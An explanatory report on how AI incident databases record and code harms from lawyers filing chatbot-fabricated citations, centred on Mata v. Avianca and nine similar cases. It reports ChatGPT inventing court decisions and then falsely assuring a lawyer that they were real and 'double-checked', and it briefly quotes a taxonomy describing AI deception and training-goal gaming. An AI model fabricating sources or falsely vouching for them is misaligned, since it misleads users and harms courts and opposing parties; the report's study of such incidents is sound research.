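# How AI incident databases code harms caused by people who relied on false AI outputs

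## False citations, the people who file them and the databases that record them

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which an artificial intelligence system played some part in harm. Researchers and policymakers use them to count these events and look for patterns. Sometimes the system causes the harm directly, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. In other cases, a person causes harm by relying on the system's false output. For example, a chatbot makes up a court case, a lawyer cites it to a judge, and the other side pays its own lawyers to find out that the case does not exist. It is not obvious whether a database should record the cause as the chatbot that made up the case or the lawyer who cited it.

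These events all follow the same four steps. A system produces a false output. A person believes it, or at least does not check it. The person then acts on it by filing, publishing or following it, and the act harms someone, who may be the person who acted. This is called human-mediated harm, because the output does no harm until a person acts on it.

Lawyers' mistakes are comparatively easy to find, because court proceedings are public and judges punish false claims. But Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* also gives examples from journalism, software, academic research and government consulting, and some of the people involved knew that AI systems make errors. The article also describes experiments on how readily people defer to machines or check their output. In one, participants sorted images into civilians and enemy combatants while a robot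 commented at random on their choices. Their first judgements were mostly right, but they changed most of the ones the robot disagreed with. In another, researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, summarises academic sources badly, and those students checked its summaries more often. A similar warning about mathematics had no significant effect. These were laboratory tasks, and the participants had no professional duty to check anything, but the results are a reason not to assume that someone who skips the check is unusually careless or dishonest.

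### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in a federal court in Manhattan. Judge Castel reconstructed the events almost day by day in his sanctions opinion of June 22, 2023.

Roberto Mata claimed that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, sued in a state court. Avianca moved the case to a federal court where Schwartz had no right to practise, so Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than twenty-five years, signed the papers while Schwartz continued to do the work. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability for international flights. Schwartz wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

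His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and he assumed that it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had suspended the time limit. ChatGPT returned general remarks about the treaty and the conclusion he wanted, but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and "more cases". As Castel put it, "the chatbot complied by making them up." In the prompts that Castel quotes from this stage, the lawyer never asked whether any such cases existed.

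The filing of March 1, 2023 cited six invented decisions. LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury after reading it for style, without looking up any of the authorities. The most elaborate of the six was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which was attributed to a federal appeals court and had a docket number, a citation and a panel of real judges. It began as a claim over a man's death and turned, without explanation, into a different man's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board an overbooked flight. The docket number belonged to another case, several of the precedents cited in the decision did not exist either, and the text broke off without a conclusion.

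Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15 that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and later testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere he could not access. Neither man withdrew anything. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was away on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away, and on April 25 he swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. The affidavit included copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions and attributed them to an unnamed "online database". A month later the programmer Simon Willison went through the court file and noticed that five of the attachments were screenshots of ChatGPT, with a button from its interface still visible (*Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge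 is not amused*, 2023).

Schwartz did not disclose where the cases came from until May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. He attached screenshots from his phone in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and available on the standard legal databases. One reply, which Willison quotes, included an apology for earlier confusion and a claim that "double-checking" had confirmed the case.

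Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. His May affidavit presented the replies as assurances that had misled him, suggesting that he had asked before at least one of the filings. In June he declared that he had asked only after the judge's order of May 4, when he already suspected that the cases were not real, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the contradiction against him. The May account makes the chatbot's assurance a second false output that helped cause a filing, but the June account places it after every false filing, too late to have caused any.

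At the June 8 hearing, the firm's lawyer pleaded "carelessness, not bad faith", according to Neumeister (2023) in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them into citing*. The outcome depended on that distinction because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, so the law required him to find subjective bad faith. If Avianca had asked for the sanctions, an objectively unreasonable filing could have been enough.

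Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would not show bad faith, but that Schwartz knew facts that made it highly probable that the cases did not exist, and avoided confirming it. Lawyers call this conscious avoidance, and courts can treat it as equivalent to knowledge. Schwartz had also described ChatGPT as a supplement to his research when it was the only source of his substantive arguments. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing, and had lied about the vacation.

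Most of this concerns what the lawyers did after others questioned the citations, and Castel remarked that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done in March or April. It is less clear how innocent the first filing was, because Schwartz's testimony doesn't establish whether he had looked for *Varghese* before March 1 or only before April 25. A footnote in the opinion leaves the question open.

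The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a joint penalty of 5,000 dollars, and to write to Mata and to each judge whom the invented opinions named as an author. Castel accepted that their remorse was sincere and that they had not acted for financial gain. His list of harms is long for such a small fine:

- The opposing party loses time and money, and the court loses time.
- The client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported.
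- Judges may suffer in reputation, as may parties to whom a fake opinion attributes fictional conduct.
- The public grows more cynical about lawyers and courts.
- Some future litigant may defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is authentic.

While defending the lawyers against sanctions, their own counsel accidentally listed three of the invented cases as authorities in a brief, then caught the mistake.

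### Error, deception and misuse

A false output is any untrue statement that an AI system produces, whatever the cause. The press usually calls it a hallucination. Both *Varghese* and the assurance that it existed were false outputs.

Model deception is narrower. It covers systems that induce a false belief because doing so serves some objective, and systems that assert what their own information indicates is false. Willison called ChatGPT's claim that the cases were on legal databases "a flat out lie", and pointed out that ChatGPT could not have double-checked anything. A few lines later he explained the same reply as the statistically likely continuation of a conversation in which someone asks "are you sure?". If that explanation is right, "lie" describes how the reply reads, not how it was produced. Schwartz later described a program that responds to prompts without regard for truth. His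 description fits neither half of the definition, since being indifferent to the truth is not the same as asserting something against one's own information.

One could argue that the falsehood served an objective, since the prompts asked for supporting decisions and inventing some was a way to satisfy the request. But a system can satisfy a request with false text without producing it to make someone believe it. Determining which happened would require evidence about the model, such as whether it held any information that the case was unreal. The court had the prompts and replies, and its task was to judge the lawyers.

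User error means that a person relies on an output in good faith but without the checking that the task required. The March 1 filing is user error if Schwartz's account of it is true. Before the hearing, Willison wrote that he found that account plausible for the first batch of citations but much less so for the copies filed in April. He had tried to get ChatGPT to expand *Varghese* into a full decision and found it surprisingly hard to do without triggering obvious warnings, though a later prompt sometimes worked. He ran his tests in late May, and the model may have behaved differently when Schwartz used it.

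People who classify incidents use "misuse" in two senses. Someone misuses a system deliberately when they use it to harm or deceive, and carelessly when they use it, without intending harm, for a task it is unfit for or without the precautions it needs. Careless misuse overlaps almost entirely with user error, and the March filing could carry either label. The April affidavit is closer to deliberate misuse, because the lawyers gave a judge generated text as copies of real decisions when one of them had strong reason to think it wasn't. Castel found conscious avoidance and false statements, but he did not find that anyone had set out to have a chatbot forge case law.

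So a single event can be given at least four labels, depending on which filing the coder reads, whose testimony they believe and what they assume about the model. A coder working from a newspaper summary has to choose among these labels with much less information than the judge had.

### The trackers

Five collections record events of this kind, or could.

The AI Incident Database gathers news reports and groups those about the same event under one number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written from the editors' perspective, describes a catalogue of more than 750 events that harmed individuals or society, and a platform that can run several classification schemes side by side. People edit the entries. The entry on Mata, *Incident 541*, names two editors and links to 58 reports, but a language model assigned the cause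 codes on that page after processing the reports.

Those codes have the same origin as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which takes raw reports from the AI Incident Database instead of collecting its own. The reports cover about 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, and a language-model pipeline sorts them by risk, cause, harm and severity. The tracker grew out of a tool by Simon Mylius. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* says the tool was built mainly because there could be more reports than human coders can handle. MIT claims that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The pilot check in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used ten incidents across seven categories of risk, too few to show how the tool handles false citations.

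The OECD hosts the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which an expert group on AI incidents develops. A commercial news service supplies clusters of articles that mention AI. OpenAI's language models classify each cluster as an AI incident, an AI hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so) or neither. They also write the summary and fill in the type of harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes no step in which a person reviews individual entries. By May 2026 the monitor listed roughly 14,900 incidents and hazards, many times the number in the AI Incident Database.

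Contributors to the AIAAIC repository, an independent initiative, log incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms around the world by hand. Because the repository includes controversies, a public dispute about a system can be enough for an entry.

Damien Charlotin, a research fellow at the business school HEC Paris, works from court decisions instead of news. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 cases by May 2026, and the software vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 on its page on October 12. Charlotin includes a case when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, and he uses his own judgement to include some cases where AI use was only alleged. For each case he records the party that used AI, the tool if known, the kind of fabrication and the penalty. A judge has therefore already looked at the conduct before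 Charlotin adds an entry, which the other four collections do not require, though it happens to be true of some of their entries.

These collections can be compared on three points. The first is whom each one names: the company that built the system, the person who relied on it, or the people harmed as a result. The second is what cause it assigns, and whether its codes can record a person's state of mind as well as a machine's error. The third is what harm it lists, since the judge in Mata counted half a dozen kinds and a database may have a single field for harm.

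## How the AI Incident Database names developer, deployer and harmed party

Editors admit an event, such as a false citation, to the AI Incident Database only if it fits the definition of an AI incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated".

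"Alleged" means that the editors do not rule on whether a claim is true. One public source can be enough if it supports the essential facts. The word "event" excludes general warnings. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called the definition "eventy" because a risk counts only once it has come about. Submissions that did not meet this test piled up in the review queue in the two years after launch, and editors now have a separate category of "issues" for harms that have not yet happened. An AI system is "implicated" if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. It need not be the main cause, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors that "implicated" does not mean that anyone has proved a defect or that the developer broke the law.

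An invented citation meets the definition once it enters a "consequential legal workflow", for example when a lawyer files it with a court. If the lawyer catches it in a private draft, editors normally treat it as a product error or an issue. They usually do the same with a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on. The database therefore collects false outputs only when a person has passed them on or acted on them, so an entry about a false citation has a human participant from the start.

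A submitter fills in a form with a single source's address, headline, author, dates and full text, and the source becomes a "report". If the event already has an incident number, an editor attaches the report to it. If not, the editor opens a new entry and writes a title, a description of about 500 characters and, where useful, a note. The editor also fills in the developer, deployer, harmed parties and AI systems involved. By May 2026 the AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports, the number in the title of its talk *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

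Editors can also classify a new event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. The database groups variants under the first incident instead of listing them separately. Read literally, this rule would make many later ChatGPT citation cases variants of Mata. But the editors have given separate numbers to a Johannesburg defamation case, a lawsuit over Alabama's prisons and an Oklahoma judge's order in a family case, all with citations reportedly from ChatGPT. Atherton and McGregor allow separate listings where merging would hide distinct actors, places or official responses. They also advise against classifying an event as a variant when the system involved is unknown, which is common in court cases. The number of false-citation incidents in the database therefore depends partly on editors' discretion.

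Most of the entries discussed here predate the current (second) version of Atherton and McGregor's guide, dated October 1, 2026. Editors should now date a defective filing by the day the lawyer filed it, for example, but the entry on Mata uses the date of Castel's order, May 4, 2023, two months after the first false filing. Such differences are not necessarily mistakes by the standards of the time.

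### Developer, deployer and harmed party

On each incident's public page, the AI Incident Database combines the party fields into one sentence of the form "Alleged: X developed an AI system deployed by Y, which harmed Z." For the Mata case, it lists OpenAI as the developer, Schwartz and LoDuca as the deployers, and Schwartz, LoDuca and Mata as the people harmed.

The developer is whoever built, trained or supplied the technology, and editors are not supposed to guess who that is. In Incident 960, lawyers suing Walmart over a hoverboard cited fake cases to a federal court in Wyoming. ChatGPT is blamed in two of the attached headlines, but the editor entered only the general class "Large language model developers" as the developer.

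Atherton and McGregor define a deployer as whoever "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system in a real setting, and their examples include ordinary users and attackers. This definition is much broader than the word suggests, since it isn't limited to organisations that set up a system for others to use, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. Schwartz is a deployer because he intentionally used a chatbot by typing questions into it. OpenAI runs the chatbot and offers it to the public, so one could say that it "operated" the system too, but the editors entered it only as the developer.

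The definition fits LoDuca less well, since he signed a filing that Schwartz had researched. It also fits only loosely for Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer who appealed a client's sentence in *United States v. Farris*. Howe admitted that he had "staff" use CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, to draft two briefs, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. He told the appeals court that he was otherwise unfamiliar with the program (*United States v. Farris*, 2026). The editor entered him as a deployer, which the word "authorized" allows, but the description presents Howe as using the tool himself and omits the staff.

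In these entries, the deployer is usually the person answerable for the filing, who may not have used the chatbot. Recording that person is sensible, because it is easier to establish who signed a filing than who typed a prompt. But readers who take "deployer" literally will sometimes conclude that the wrong person used the chatbot.

The database often names lawyers as both deployers and harmed parties. In the Walmart case, Judge Kelly Rankin fined three lawyers a total of 5,000 dollars and removed one of them, Rudwin Ayala, from the case. The editor listed all three and their two firms as deployers, and listed the three lawyers and their clients as harmed parties. Atherton and McGregor define a harmed party as anyone who experienced the adverse consequence. The fined lawyers fit that definition, but the judge fined them for their own conduct, whereas the clients suffered from someone else's.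 These two entries don't list the opposing parties, Avianca and Walmart, as harmed, although Castel put the opposing party first in his list of harms.

Editors have not consistently listed deployers as harmed parties when they too suffer consequences. Howe lost his pay for the appeal and faced possible discipline, but the database's *Incident 1572* (2026) lists him only as a deployer. It lists his client, the appeals court and some broader classes and interests as the harmed parties.

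The fields match the events least well in *Concord v. Anthropic*. Music publishers had sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, over song lyrics. Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins submitted expert testimony with citations in which Claude had got titles and authors' names wrong. The lawyers' manual review missed the errors. Anthropic called it an honest mistake, and a lawyer from the firm told the judge that the firm was responsible.

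The database lists Anthropic as the developer, the deployer and one of the harmed parties in *Incident 1074*. It lists Latham and eight lawyers only as harmed parties, even though the incident's title attributes the errors to "Claude AI Use by Defense Counsel". Under the practice the editors used for Schwartz, Latham would be the deployer. Perhaps the editor regarded the lawyers as acting for Anthropic, but in his note he explains only that he named them because the court's docket lists them as the filing's authors.

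The same entry once also listed Claude itself as a developer and a deployer. Atherton and McGregor give high priority to correcting entries that list a product in a field meant for people and organisations. The database's *Judicial integrity* page now lists Claude only as an implicated system, so the editors have probably fixed the error.

### Doubt about who used AI, or whether anyone did

The developer, deployer and harmed party fields have no option to mark an entry as uncertain. Editors show uncertainty with words such as "reportedly" in the title and description, or explain it in the optional note.

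The clearest example comes from *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario estate dispute. On April 25, 2025, the lawyer Jisuh Lee signed a factum, or written argument. Some of the cases it cited were irrelevant or misdescribed, and others did not exist. At a hearing on May 1, Justice Myers asked Lee whether artificial intelligence "like ChatGPT" had prepared the document. She said her office did not usually do that, but she would have to check with her clerk. On May 6, he ordered her to show why he should not hold her in contempt of court. *Use of fake cases by U.K. lawyer qualifies as professional misconduct* (Thiele, 2025) discussed the case nine days later, before he had ruled on contempt.

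In an unusually careful note to the database's *Incident 1099*, the editor quotes the exchange and explains that they did not tag ChatGPT as the system because the judge had mentioned it only as an illustration. The editor adds that Lee is tagged as the deployer, but that her answer leaves open the possibility that someone else used the tool. The note helps readers who open the page, but the deployer field lists only Lee.

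In a London housing case, it was unclear whether anyone had used AI. Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, sought priority housing from the London Borough of Haringey. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five nonexistent cases in his claim. Mr Justice Ritchie considered this professional misconduct, as reported in Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced "fake citations" to court*. But he could not find that AI was to blame, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases*. Forey denied using generative AI. In June 2025 the Divisional Court gave AI use as one of two possible explanations, according to the summary on the database's *Legal professionals* page.

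*The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not*, from the law report publisher ICLR, notes that the first court had looked at effect and not cause. Ritchie could reach his decision without knowing where the cases came from, because lawyers must not put fake cases before a judge, whoever or whatever wrote them. The event belongs in the AI Incident Database, however, only if an AI system was involved in producing the citations.

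The editors admitted it anyway, as incident 1813. Their definition allows this, since it requires only an allegation, and Haringey's lawyers had made one. Forey therefore appears as the deployer of a system she says she did not use. The court had ordered her and Haringey Law Centre, the charity that instructed her, to pay 4,000 pounds in costs. The editors listed the charity as a harmed party, but not Forey.

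*Coomer v. Lindell* is a defamation suit in Colorado against Mike Lindell, chief executive of MyPillow. In February 2025 his lawyers, Christopher Kachouroff and Jennifer DeMaster, filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. They said they had filed an early draft by mistake and had not realised it until the judge questioned them 55 days later, according to ABA Journal's *Vacation, mistaken filing led to order to show cause*.

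Judge Nina Wang questioned that account, because a mix-up between drafts does not explain how false citations got into any draft. She wrote that neither lawyer had explained how this happened "absent the use of generative artificial intelligence" or gross carelessness, and she fined each of them 3,000 dollars (ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned for fake case citations*). Both could be true, since a lawyer who files a chatbot's citations unread has arguably also been grossly careless. Michigan Public (2025) reported without qualification that the lawyers had used AI, which may well be right, but the sentence quoted from the ruling does not establish it.

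The database's description of *Coomer* opens with the lawyers "reportedly" using generative AI and ends with the judge's two explanations. In its fields, the database lists both lawyers and their firm as deployers and as harmed parties. It codes the Walmart case, where the lawyers had admitted that AI produced the citations, in much the same way.

The deployer field holds a lawyer's name in all three cases, although it was unclear in *Ko* which person had used a tool, in the London case whether anyone had, and in *Coomer* whether AI or plain carelessness explained the errors. The word "alleged" does not distinguish these cases, because it is part of the field's name and so also applies to Howe, who conceded in court that AI had produced his false quotations.

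### The actor in the title

Atherton and McGregor let editors begin a title with the system, the developer or the deployer, and the editors' choice affects who seems to have acted. The *Farris* entry is titled "Westlaw CoCounsel Reportedly Generated False Legal Quotations in United States v. Farris", and a reader of the title alone would not learn that a lawyer was involved. The title of *Incident 1658* begins with the lawyers, "State Farm Defense Counsel Acknowledged AI-Assisted Filings", followed by the name of the case and the fabricated authorities.

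The conduct behind these titles was similar. Howe admitted filing briefs without properly verifying what CoCounsel had produced. Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's lawyers, admitted that she had used a legal AI tool called Irys and failed to verify some citations. The errors differed, but not in a way that explains the titles' wording. In *Farris* the quotations were false but the cases were real, whereas the opposing lawyer in the State Farm case complained of "cases that do not exist", as CalMatters reported. If anything, one might expect a title to make the tool its subject when the tool had invented whole cases.

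Other titles assign the roles differently. In the title of the Mata entry, ChatGPT produces the false case law and legal counsel presents it. *Incident 709* concerns a person in Manchester who, without a lawyer, presented false citations from ChatGPT. The title describes this litigant as "misled", which makes the user a victim of the tool. That has some support, because the judge found the submissions inadvertent and imposed no penalty. But "misled" could mean either that the system deceived the litigant or that the litigant believed an ordinary false output, and the judge's finding concerned only the litigant.

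Editors sometimes hedge established facts in titles, too. The London entry's title includes "Reportedly Fictitious Citations Suspected of Being AI-Generated", but a judge had found the citations to be fake, so only the suspicion of AI needed a hedge. In the *Coomer* title, the lawyers are "Reportedly Sanctioned", though nobody disputes the sanction. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to state a court's formal findings directly, and remind researchers that a title is an editorial summary, not a finding of liability or technical causation.

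### What the party fields can and cannot express

The party fields work well for incidents that involve several parties. An editor can enter as many parties as the sources support, give one party more than one role, and add general classes such as "Law firms" so that others can find similar cases. Someone studying legal filings can therefore retrieve the company that made the tool, the lawyer who filed the citations and the client harmed as a result, without having to decide who was to blame.

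The fields cannot record what any of these participants knew, checked or intended. Schwartz, Robinson and Forey are all listed as alleged deployers, though Schwartz had reason to doubt *Varghese*, Robinson left some of her citations unverified, and Forey denied having used generative AI. Similarly, OpenAI would appear in the developer field whether the invented cases were an ordinary error or model deception.

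Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse, meaning deliberate harmful use, from failure, such as a legal drafting tool fabricating an authority that ends up in court. They offer the distinction as an aid to analysis, and none of the party fields records it. Evidence of whether a lawyer was careless or dishonest is sometimes in the description or the editor's note, but more often in the attached reports. A researcher who uses only the party fields will find Schwartz and Robinson in the same role and won't learn that a judge found bad faith in Schwartz's case.

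## How the AI Incident Database assigns a main cause

The AI Incident Database has a separate block of codes below the party fields, with three for an incident's cause and two for its type of risk. The block is labeled "Machine-Classified" because a language model assigned the codes. In both *Mata* and *Ko v. Li*, the Ontario estate dispute, a lawyer filed citations to decisions that did not exist, and the outcome is coded as unintentional. The codes for *Mata* list AI as the main cause and false or misleading information as the risk, while those for *Ko v. Li* list a human as the main cause and an AI system's lack of capability as the risk.

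### The MIT taxonomies

The codes come from two taxonomies in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) because published lists of AI risks use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. They collected 74 documents, extracted 1,725 risks, and sorted them by cause and by domain (the kind of hazard or harm). The definitions below come from the version of the paper published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026.

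Under the causal taxonomy, each risk gets exactly one level in each of three categories.

| Category | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | "caused by a decision or action made by humans" |
| Entity | AI | "caused by a decision or action made by an AI system" |
| Entity | Other | arises from "human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone", or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified |
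| Intent | Intentional | "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Unintentional | "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Other | the source does not make the intent clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | occurs before anyone deploys the AI |
| Timing | Post-deployment | occurs after training and deployment |
| Timing | Other | spans both phases, or the source gives no clear time |

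"Deployment" here means that end users, not just developers, have the product, according to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, which describes the fields. The term is unrelated to the "deployer" field, where the database lists the lawyer. Of the 988 coded incidents counted on that page, 958 are post-deployment. Any false citation a lawyer gets from a public chatbot will also be post-deployment, so these cases all receive the same timing code.

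The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. (The database uses an earlier version with 23.) Four of the subdomains matter most for false outputs:

- 3.1, false or misleading information, covers systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". Users may come to hold inaccurate beliefs and lose some of their autonomy, and people who act on false beliefs can suffer "physical, emotional, or material harms".
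- 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use, covers users "anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems" in ways that lead to emotional or material dependence, or to inappropriate relationships with a system or expectations of it. Malicious actors can exploit this trust. Harm can also follow from "inappropriate use of AI in critical situations", such as a medical emergency, and overreliance can reduce autonomy and weaken social ties.
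- 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, covers systems that "act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals or values", especially those of designers or users. People may introduce such behaviour during development, for instance when a system learns to score well on a training measure without doing what its designers wanted. The system may then use manipulation or deception to gain power, spread copies of itself or achieve some other goal.
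- 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, covers systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". The resulting errors can have serious consequences, especially in critical applications or in areas that call for moral reasoning.

An invented citation fits at least three of these. The chatbot produced incorrect information (3.1) because it could not do legal research reliably (7.3), and the lawyer trusted it too much (5.1). Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a kind of search engine is an example of an inappropriate expectation. The definition of 3.1 also covers harm that occurs through a person's actions, since it mentions people who make decisions based on false beliefs. A coder can therefore choose 3.1 without implying anything about whether the person should have checked the citation.

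Slattery and colleagues let a risk belong to several domains, but the tracker that applies their taxonomy to incidents allows only one. A coder who chooses 3.1 for a false citation therefore has to leave out the overreliance (5.1). This seems to happen often, since the database's five most common domains account for 948 of the 988 coded incidents. That leaves at most 40 for socioeconomic and environmental harm and human-computer interaction, the domain that contains 5.1, together. Code 7.1 is also rare, because 253 of the 261 incidents in its domain have code 7.3, which leaves eight for all the other subdomains.

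### Mylius's classification procedure

In an April 2025 post on the AI Incident Database's blog, Simon Mylius described his tool as a proof of concept. For each incident, the tool makes two calls to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. In the first call, the model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident and identifies the harms they mention. It then assigns the domain, the subdomain and the three cause codes.

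In the second call, the model rates how severe each harm was, on a scale covering ten categories. This time it gets only structured information about the harms, without the commentary in the original reports. Mylius separated the two steps because he had found that commentary contributed to misclassifications. The tool also rates its confidence, based on whether the reports contained enough information, and stores a short justification for every classification. These justifications appear on the tracker's own site, but the incident pages of the AI Incident Database show only the codes.

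The precaution against commentary therefore protects the severity ratings but not the cause codes. A columnist's opinion about whether to blame ChatGPT or the lawyer is part of the text from which the model picks a main cause. This may be hard to avoid, because the cause has to come from the reports, and a summary without any commentary might also leave out facts that matter.

Mylius gave an error estimate only for severity. Spot checks suggested that roughly 20 percent of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give, and a few were much further off. He gave no comparable figure for the cause codes, and the severity estimate can't be used to infer how often the main cause is right.

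MIT's pilot check of June 2026 included the cause codes. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research coded the ten incidents separately and then reached a consensus. The team compared eight language models with that consensus, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. On the cause codes, every model agreed with the consensus clearly more often than the two reviewers had agreed with each other. MIT called assigning these codes the easiest of the five classification tasks.

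The agreement between the reviewers and the models is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about the main cause. MIT calculated a single score from 30 ratings of entity, intent and timing. Timing is almost always post-deployment, so a third of the ratings were probably easy. Only one of the ten incidents came from the misinformation domain. The reviewers also used the same reports and instructions as the models, so agreement shows that a person would choose the same code after reading the same articles, but not that the articles had the cause right.

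Since 2025, a company called Arcola AI has taken over the pipeline and the severity scale has grown to 13 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*. MIT plans to run a larger validation study and reclassify all the reports with a newer model and revised instructions. It has also suggested that a model could score how relevant each category is instead of choosing one. A false citation could then score highly on 3.1, 5.1 and 7.3.

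### The codes in ten false-citation entries

Five further entries can be set beside Mata, Ko, the Manchester litigant, the Walmart case and *Concord v. Anthropic*.

According to *Incident 615* in the AI Incident Database, Zachariah Crabill, a young lawyer in Colorado Springs, put cases invented by ChatGPT into a motion. His firm dismissed him, and a judge suspended him from practice for a year and a day. *Incident 623* concerns Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who was seeking an early end to his supervised release. Cohen got false citations from Google's chatbot Bard and passed them to his lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the Mata case), who included them in a motion without knowing they were false. The judge declined to sanction Cohen.

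Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, gave expert evidence in defence of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. His affidavit allegedly cited nonexistent academic sources, and the AI Incident Database lists ChatGPT as their possible origin (*Incident 852*). In *Lacey v. State Farm* (*Incident 1073*), two law firms had to pay $31,000 after filing a brief with erroneous AI-generated citations. The judge called their conduct reckless. The firms had not disclosed their use of AI or verified its output, and their corrected brief contained more errors.

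The most recent of the five is *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a Tennessee case covered in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1447*. A federal appeals court sanctioned two lawyers in March 2026 for more than two dozen fake citations and for misrepresenting facts. The lawyers reportedly had not answered when the court asked whether they used generative AI.

All ten entries have the codes "unintentional" and "post-deployment", so the table shows only the codes that differ between entries. The codes for Hancock come from a staging copy of the AI Incident Database's website, where developers test changes, so the live entry may differ.

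| Incident | Case | Source of the false citations, according to the entry | Main cause | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 541 | *Mata v. Avianca* | ChatGPT | AI | 3.1 |
| 615 | Crabill, Colorado | ChatGPT | AI | 3.1 |
| 623 | Cohen, New York | Google Bard, by Cohen's account | AI | 3.1 |
| 709 | Unrepresented litigant, Manchester | ChatGPT | AI | 3.1 |
| 852 | Hancock affidavit, Minnesota | Possibly ChatGPT | Human | 3.1 |
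| 960 | Walmart hoverboard suit, Wyoming | AI, product not specified | AI | 3.1 |
| 1073 | *Lacey v. State Farm*, California | AI, product not specified | Human | 3.1 |
| 1074 | *Concord v. Anthropic*, California | Claude | AI | 3.1 |
| 1099 | *Ko v. Li*, Ontario | Suspected AI | Human | 7.3 |
| 1447 | *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Tennessee | Suspected AI | AI | 3.1 |

These ten cases are not a random sample. Eight are American, and several are famous. Seven out of ten is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the database lists the AI as the main cause in false-citation cases.

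Some newer entries in the AI Incident Database have no MIT codes. *Incident 1533* (2026) covers *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from the case because filings from both sides contained hallucinated citations. The entry names the lawyers but assigns no cause. *Incident 1571* (2026) also has no cause codes. It concerns two immigration lawyers in California whose briefs were probably the work of unlicensed writers using AI without permission.

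### One slot for the main cause

Human-mediated harm requires both a false output and a person who passes it on. The definitions do not give coders a rule for deciding which of the two is the main cause. The AI Incident Database gives "generating harmful content" as an example of an AI cause and "improper use of AI systems" as an example of a human one. Both examples apply when a lawyer files a chatbot's fabrications without reading them.

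A coder could adopt either of two defensible rules of their own. They could trace the falsehood to its origin, which would make AI the main cause in all ten entries, or at least in those where someone had established that AI was used. Or they could find the last chance to stop the harm, which would make a human the main cause in all ten, because a person filed or signed every document. The mixture in the table suggests that the language model applied neither rule consistently.

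In the Cohen case, Bard invented the citations and Cohen passed them to his lawyer, who filed them. The main cause is coded as "AI". One could defend this choice because neither man knew the cases were false, but the lawyer had a professional duty to check them, and the code doesn't show that he was involved. *Withers* would be harder to code. Two of the four lawyers, on opposite sides of the case, used AI tools, and the court punished the other two for failing to verify filings that they had signed or authorised. A coder would have to choose "AI", "Human" or "Other" for the whole case.

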